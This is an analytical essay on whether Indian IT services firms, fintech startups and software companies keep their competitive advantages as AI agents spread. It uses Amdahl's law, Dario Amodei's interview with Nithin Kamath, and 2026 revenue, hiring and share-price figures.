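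Moving to OpenAI might not help, because InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents as arms race with OpenAI heats* (2026) describes the launch as part of a contest between the two labs. Rogo could still keep growing, as Harvey did after Claude for Legal came out, but the better test will again be whether existing customers renew at the same price after trying Anthropic's templates.

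### Whom the rules protect

Checking a new supplier costs a bank about the same whether the supplier has twenty employees or five thousand. If, for example, a bank spends $60,000 to vet a new supplier but only $10,000 to approve another product from a supplier it already uses, a startup has to save the bank $50,000 more than the existing supplier just to match it. Once the bank has approved the startup, the same cost helps to keep the next startup out. Rules on suppliers therefore protect existing suppliers, which for most banks means a large software company.

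Anthropic can enter this market by working with such a company. FIS provides technology to thousands of financial institutions. It is building an agent with Anthropic that it expects to cut money-laundering investigations from days to minutes, and it plans others for credit decisions, fraud and keeping depositors. FIS already has contracts with banks and long experience of what their regulators want, so Anthropic doesn't need to acquire either.

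A finished agent from FIS is a bigger threat than a template to a startup that sells money-laundering checks to small banks. A small bank may have nobody who could adapt a template, but it can buy a finished agent from a supplier it has used for years. In Anthropic's announcement, FIS promises that its clients "won't need to build this infrastructure themselves". FIS was still building the first agent in May, so a startup with a working product had some time before it faced this competition.

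The established data suppliers are in a stronger position than either. Moody's can sell the same records through Claude, through a startup's product or directly to the bank, so it gets paid whichever one the bank prefers. Startups have to license such data too. If a startup's product is mainly Claude plus Moody's data, Anthropic and Moody's can now offer that combination without the startup.

Regulators can also change the rules a moat depends on. The agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance after American banks had used it for fifteen years. In India, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in October that the regulator was finalising AI guidelines with tiered requirements, including kill switches and human oversight. It was also exploring a sandbox where companies could test new tools under controlled conditions (IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market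 reforms* (2026)). Strict guidelines would favour firms that already have compliance staff, while a sandbox would help new companies get started. SEBI had not yet issued the guidelines in mid-November, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

Amodei's example works best for a startup that gets the licence itself. A registered investment adviser in JP Nagar could use Claude to advise ten thousand people and take responsibility for the advice. To compete directly, Anthropic would have to register, follow SEBI's rules and accept the same responsibility to each client. Amodei said this work made no sense for his company, and nothing Anthropic has released for finance suggests that its position has changed.

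That protection is expensive. Suppose 10,000 clients each pay 2,000 rupees a year, for total revenue of 20 million rupees. If one client in 200 loses 100,000 rupees because of bad advice, and the adviser has to cover every loss, it owes 5 million rupees, or a quarter of its revenue. Under Regulation 16C, the adviser can't blame the model. It can reduce these losses by paying qualified people to check the advice, but that makes it more like an ordinary advisory firm with good software. Zerodha can spread such costs over a large business that already has its licence, while a new founder has to pay them before she has many clients.

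## Indian IT services: relationships, institutions and the physical world

Zerodha has a broker's licence, which Anthropic lacks. The IT services companies Kamath watched grow in Bangalore have no such protection, because anyone may write software for a bank or a shop without a licence.

Suppose a British insurer handles its claims on a system written in the 1990s. It hires Infosys to connect the system to a new phone app, keep both running, and fix whatever breaks at night. Most of the engineers work in India, where salaries are lower than in London. Infosys either charges for their time or quotes a fixed price based on how many people it will need and for how long.

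In both cases, revenue depends on the number of people doing the work. Infosys took in $5.145 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). It had 332,542 employees, which works out to about $62,000 per employee a year. If coding agents let four engineers do the work of ten, the insurer will ask why it is paying for ten. It might also give the agents to its own staff instead of hiring Infosys.

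### The man behind the steam engine

Kamath used an analogy with steam engines to ask Amodei about the threat. An engine needs a person to operate it at first, but later machines need fewer and fewer people. He asked whether the IT companies were in the operator's position, and what would happen to them in ten years if the tool no longer needed an operator.

Amodei accepted that agents would automate more and more, and called this "a problem for everyone", including Anthropic. But he expected other moats to become more important as software got easier to write. In The Singju Post's transcript, he names work in the physical world, relationships, and knowledge of how institutions work.

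In the insurer's case, the relationship might be with an account manager whom the head of IT has called in emergencies for ten years. The institutional knowledge might be that the claims department refuses any change to its software in January, when winter storms cause the most claims. The physical work might be replacing network equipment in forty branch offices. Amodei said that models "have not done a lot in the physical world", and he expects robotics to come at some point, as a separate development.

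NDTV's *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?* attributes the steam engine comparison to Amodei and presents it as a story about rising productivity. In the transcript, Kamath makes the comparison to suggest that the operator ends up with nothing to do. The article therefore includes Amodei's reassurance but omits the objection that prompted it.

Amodei also had a commercial interest in reassuring these companies. He told Kamath that Anthropic was beginning to work with "most or all" of the large Indian IT firms. In the week of his visit, Anthropic opened a Bengaluru office and announced a deal with Infosys to supply AI to companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and software development, as India Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman And Anthropic's Dario Amodei Hail India's AI Leadership* (2026) reports. Infosys can bring Claude to hundreds of large companies that already trust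 it, so Amodei was unlikely to say publicly that Infosys would fail.

### Amdahl's law

To explain why the other moats would matter more, Amodei cited Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that can be split among them. The rest takes as long as before and limits the total gain. The usual formula is:

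S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

In a 100-day project with 40 days of coding, p is 0.4. If AI makes coding ten times faster, s is 10 and S is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. The coding then takes 4 days, and the whole project takes 64.

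| Coding becomes | Days of coding | Days in total | Whole project becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 20 | 80 | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 4 | 64 | 1.56 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60.4 | 1.66 times faster |
| Instant | 0 | 60 | 1.67 times faster |

Faster coding alone cannot bring the project below 60 days. The first tenfold improvement saves 36 days and the next saves fewer than four, so a company that wants to go even faster has to improve something other than coding.

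The formula assumes that the other 60 days stay the same. They could get longer, because someone has to test all the code an agent writes in an afternoon. If testing takes ten more days, the project takes 74 days. They could also get shorter, since AI can run tests, write training manuals and draft the weekly report to the client. Amodei expects AI to eventually do software engineering from end to end. The slowest part of the job will therefore keep changing, and a company that has built its business around today's slowest part may have to change again.

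### Who profits from the slow part

Amodei applied Amdahl's law, which is about time, to business advantage. He said that the parts nobody has sped up "become the most important thing", and that companies might not previously have thought of them as moats. But a company earns extra profit from a slow step only if it controls something scarce that the step needs. Otherwise, the client can get the same step from a competitor, or the delay comes from the client's own organization.

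Here is how the insurer's 100 days might divide up.

| Part of the project | Days before AI | Days after | Who controls what is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | Nobody, since competitors can rent the same models |
| Finding out what the claims staff need | 15 | 15 | The IT firm, if its people already know the insurer |
| Waiting for the security team's approval | 10 | 10 | The insurer |
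| Testing with old claims | 20 | 20 | The insurer has the records, and any good firm can run the tests |
| Installing the app and training staff | 15 | 15 | Any firm with people nearby |

In this example, the IT firm has an advantage over its competitors in only 15 of the remaining 64 days. The ten-day wait for approval now takes up more of the project than the coding, but the IT firm can't charge the insurer for the time of the insurer's own security team.

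If the firm charges $1,500 a day for the whole team, its revenue from the project falls from $150,000 to $96,000. It would need 56 per cent more projects to make up the difference. It could find them, because most large companies have a long list of software they want but can't afford. If the firm charged a fixed price of $150,000 instead, it would keep the whole saving, at least until a competitor offered to do the job for $120,000.

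Competitors do seem to be making such offers. In October, Infosys cut its revenue growth forecast for the financial year from 1.5–3 per cent to 1–2 per cent. Its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, blamed lower volumes and pricing pressure from "competitive intensity and higher demand on productivity" (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). In other words, clients know that AI makes the work faster and want to pay less for it. Venu Lambu, head of the Indian IT firm LTM, said that companies were bidding for traditional large contracts at prices that had become "a bit unmanageable".

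A firm with a good client relationship may therefore keep the client, but at a lower price. The insurer's head of IT may like the account manager and renew the contract, but still ask for a 30 per cent discount.

It is also hard for a company to keep its knowledge of an institution, because most of it is in employees' heads. About 12.7 per cent of Infosys's staff left in the year to September. If people on the insurer's account left at that rate, only about half of today's team would remain in five years. The company can have them write down what they know, but then an AI agent can read it. Knowledge that people are reluctant to write down, such as which director has to hear about a plan before the meeting, probably lasts longest.

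### The last 5 per cent

Later in the interview, Amodei made a similar argument about individuals. He said that if AI does 95 per cent of a task and a person does the other 5 per cent, the person becomes "20 times more productive". This figure follows from Amdahl's law if the AI's part takes no time, since 1 / 0.05 is 20.

Suppose a business analyst at an IT firm spends 100 minutes on each report, and AI can instantly do everything except five minutes of judgement about what the client wants. She can now finish 20 reports in the time one used to take. If she also needs five minutes to check the AI's part, she finishes only ten. If she skips the check but has to wait while the AI does its part ten times faster than she did, she finishes about seven.

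Being 20 times as productive doesn't make an analyst 20 times as valuable to her employer. If clients want twice as many reports at the lower price, the firm needs ten minutes of an analyst's time where it used to need 100, and it can do without nine of its ten analysts. The analyst who stays may earn more if few people can do her five minutes of work well, but she will have trouble getting a raise if most of her colleagues could do it.

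Amodei described this as comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade. A country can gain by making what it is least bad at, even if its neighbour is better at making everything, because the neighbour's time is limited. Similarly, as long as there isn't enough computing power for AI to do everything, people could still have useful work even when AI is better at all of it, though that work wouldn't necessarily pay well.

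He also said that things get harder once AI reaches 99 per cent. By the same formula, each person would then be 100 times as productive, so the firm would need only a fifth as many people as at 95 per cent to produce the same number of reports. Amodei's claim may be better news for founders than for employees, because a startup of five people that does the work of 100 has no staff to lay off.

### Kamath's doubt, and the radiologists

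Kamath didn't accept that relationships would protect the IT firms. He was already using AI for some of his own conversations, and thought it wasn't far-fetched that agents would maintain most business relationships in future.

Much of an account manager's work is routine, and an AI agent could send the progress reports, arrange the meetings and chase the invoices. A client such as an insurer may still want someone to come in person and take responsibility when its claims system fails. But large companies often stay with a supplier because comparing ten others would take months. If the insurer's own agent can read every competing offer in an afternoon, the relationship loses some of its value, even if the insurer still prefers to deal with people.

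Amodei replied that the chain of companies always ends with consumers, so there are always people to deal with. This applies to the insurer, whose customers may want to speak to someone after a fire. It helps Infosys much less, because Infosys deals with the insurer's IT department.

His example was radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would read scans better within five years. Amodei said that AI had become better at reading scans, but that the number of radiologists had not fallen because they now explain scans to patients and talk with them.

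He was right about the numbers, as American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 and were training more of them than before. His explanation is much weaker. Some radiologists see patients every day, particularly those who carry out procedures or specialise in breast imaging, but most still spend much of the day reading scans and writing reports for the doctors who ordered them. Many patients never meet the radiologist who read their scan. The job has survived with most of its technical work intact. Doctors order more scans than they used to, many AI tools look for only one or two conditions, and hospitals generally need a doctor to sign the report.

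If reading scans takes 60 per cent of a radiologist's time and AI makes it twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that she can handle about 43 per cent more patients. The number of scans is growing, but hospitals would need that many more patients to keep every radiologist busy. The same calculation applies to Infosys, but without the protection of a required signature, since the insurer can accept code from anyone.

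Amodei said the example might not hold everywhere, and conceded that AI may eventually surpass most people in physical work and the human touch as well. If so, every moat he had just listed is temporary, and how long AI takes to get there matters a great deal. Ten years is long enough for a company like Infosys to become a different kind of business, and longer than most startups last.

### Growth, hiring and share prices in 2026

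The Indian firms had not collapsed by the end of 2026, but they were hardly growing. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) compares their revenue in the September quarter with the quarter before, at constant exchange rates. HCLTech grew 2.3 per cent, Infosys 1.2 per cent and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, 0.5 per cent, while Wipro didn't grow. Tech Mahindra did much better, growing 7.2 per cent, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

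Infosys's revenue rose 10.7 per cent from a year earlier in rupees but only 1.5 per cent at constant exchange rates, so most of the difference came from a weaker rupee.

AI work grew from 8.2 per cent of Infosys's revenue to 10.5 per cent in one quarter. That is an increase of roughly $123 million, from about $417 million to $540 million. Total revenue grew by only about $60 million, so revenue from everything else Infosys sells must have shrunk by about $60 million, or a little over 1 per cent. Some of the shift may just be relabelling, because each company decides what counts as AI revenue and can start calling an automation project an AI project without changing much. Still, the figures fit Amodei's prediction that old advantages would fade as new ones grew.

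The companies were also hiring. Infosys added 4,480 people in the quarter and planned to hire about 20,000 graduates over the year. TCS added 4,258, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026). Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warned against reading this as a recovery, because graduates usually start in the September and December quarters. He saw no real evidence yet that AI had changed how these companies operate.

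Infosys's staff grew by 1.4 per cent in the quarter and its revenue by 1.2 per cent. If its engineers had become much more productive and the company had kept the benefit, revenue would have grown faster than staff. One quarter proves little, because new graduates take time to become useful. The figures are also consistent with engineers getting faster and clients taking the gain through lower prices. Infosys's operating margin held at 21 per cent, so if it was cutting prices, it was cutting costs as quickly.

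Its results by industry give mixed support to Amodei's idea about the physical world. Revenue from energy companies and utilities rose 7.3 per cent over the year, while revenue from technology companies fell 17.3 per cent. Technology companies are the clients best able to do the work themselves with coding agents, though Sanghrajka attributed the weakness to lower optional spending. But revenue from manufacturers, which are also physical businesses, fell 0.7 per cent.

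Investor sentiment was far worse than the companies' results. In June, RTTNews' *Indian Shares Decline As IT Stocks Slump On AI-led Disruption Worries* reported a sharp fall after the consulting firm Accenture cut its forecast. By July the sector was heading for its worst performance in 18 years, according to Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026). TCS had lost 35.7 per cent of its value in 2026 by 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

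Part of the recovery came in October, when the Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares gained 18 per cent while America's Nasdaq index lost 5.3 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026) reports that HCLTech rose nearly 4 per cent on 4 December as Nasdaq futures fell sharply. Some investors may be buying these shares as protection in case the AI boom disappoints. If so, the recovery is little evidence of how well relationships protect the companies.

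### Model makers hire their own engineers

Amodei told Kamath that Indian companies were better than Anthropic at consulting and connecting systems, "particularly for the Indian market". But they earn most of their money abroad. Infosys gets 54.6 per cent of its revenue from North America, and its sales in India fell 3.5 per cent over the year.

On 4 May 2026, ten weeks after the interview came out, Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the new company's engineers will work alongside Anthropic's to help mid-sized companies use Claude in their most important operations. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the venture in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* as direct competition for the world's largest consulting firms.

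The company launched in July as Ode, a $1.5 billion venture. It sends small teams of senior engineers into a business to find uses for AI and then build them. Its chief executive, Chris Taylor, said it was "pretty easy to imagine" Ode as a trillion-dollar company someday, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. In August Ode bought a consultancy, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg are also planning a European consultancy with offices in London and Berlin. It is expected to launch by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026). Europe is one of the regions where Infosys is still growing.

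OpenAI has done the same on a larger budget. Its services company, DeployCo, raised $4 billion and has bought two consultancies, Tomoro and Northslope, which helped bring it to several hundred engineers. 赵 relays an example from The Wall Street Journal in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed the team a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent.

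BBVA's staff already knew how their bank worked but lacked someone who knew how to build with the models. That goes against Amodei's claim that knowledge of institutions is the valuable part, though BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo and so not a neutral source. OpenAI's engineer will also have learned a good deal about credit risk at a bank.

Ode is tiny beside the companies it might compete with. It had about 160 engineers in August, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter, and Infosys has about 2,000 employees for each of those engineers. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that the labs and their investors were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. Amdahl's law helps the IT firms here, because however often Anthropic releases a new model,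 clients can't use it until someone fits it into their systems, and the IT firms have the people to do that.

The model makers need those people enough to pay for help. Anthropic has put $100 million into a partner network that includes Accenture and the IT firm Cognizant (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). OpenAI is spending $150 million on a similar network. IBM's consultants will also install OpenAI's models (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

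Partnership doesn't give any one of these firms an edge over the others. Avasant's *Anthropic Gains Enterprise Momentum Through Expanding Partner Engagements* (2026) lists 470,000 people at Deloitte, 350,000 at Cognizant and 50,000 at TCS who are to get access to Claude. When that many consultants can use Claude, a client won't pay extra for one who can. The model makers can also keep the most profitable projects for their own engineers and leave the rest to partners.

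Infosys has one advantage over Ode that Amodei didn't mention. It works with several model makers and with open-weight models, and sells software that helps clients switch between them and use fewer tokens. Ode takes a "Claude-first" approach and uses competitors' models only where Claude isn't suitable, which makes it a poor choice of adviser for a company that wants to halve its Anthropic bill.

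Ode's attempt to charge for results may matter more than the company's size. If the British insurer pays $150,000 for a working app, however long the work takes, faster coding raises the supplier's profit instead of cutting its revenue. Infosys could adopt the same pricing, but it would have to take the loss when a project goes wrong, and competition would still push down the price of anything that several firms can deliver.

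### Software companies and the chip supply chain

The day after Anthropic announced its services company, Amodei applied his argument about moats to subscription software companies at the launch of Anthropic's finance agents. He said it was "very possible" for some of them to "lose market value, go bankrupt, completely go bust", according to PYMNTS. But he thought they might do better than before if they saw which of their moats were disappearing and turned to the others.

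He added that any company of significant size has moats besides the difficulty of writing software. That is encouraging for a large company with thousands of customers, but his warning still applies to a founder whose only asset is a clever program. In April, analysts at the bank UBS thought the safest software companies were those that secure and manage other companies' data.

Cheap code could help the IT firms at the software companies' expense. If the insurer stops renting a claims product for $2 million a year and has its own version built, it will need someone to maintain it, and Infosys has done that kind of work for decades. But Ode would like the same contract, and agents will do more of the maintenance each year. Anthropic earns money from tokens either way, so it has little to lose from warning software companies.

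In February, Kamath asked Amodei what a 25-year-old should go into, excluding anything with a physical interface. Amodei still named the semiconductor supply chain, because it combines "an element of the physical world" with traditional engineering.

His reasoning fits Amdahl's law well. If AI companies can write software quickly but have to wait for chips, chipmakers can charge a lot. Chipmaking capacity really is scarce, since an advanced plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Two founders in JP Nagar can't build one, though they could design a chip or make a part that the plants need. An employee in the industry is protected only if her own skill is hard to find, and chip design is partly done in code.

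The physical supply chain also depends on AI companies continuing to spend. India's Nifty AI Catalysts share index tracks companies that provide computing infrastructure, power, cooling and construction for AI. In October, while the IT services shares rose 18 per cent, the index fell 3.79 per cent as investors wondered whether expensive data centres would pay for themselves soon enough. Kamath had a personal interest in this question because, as he told Amodei, he was investing in an Indian data centre business.
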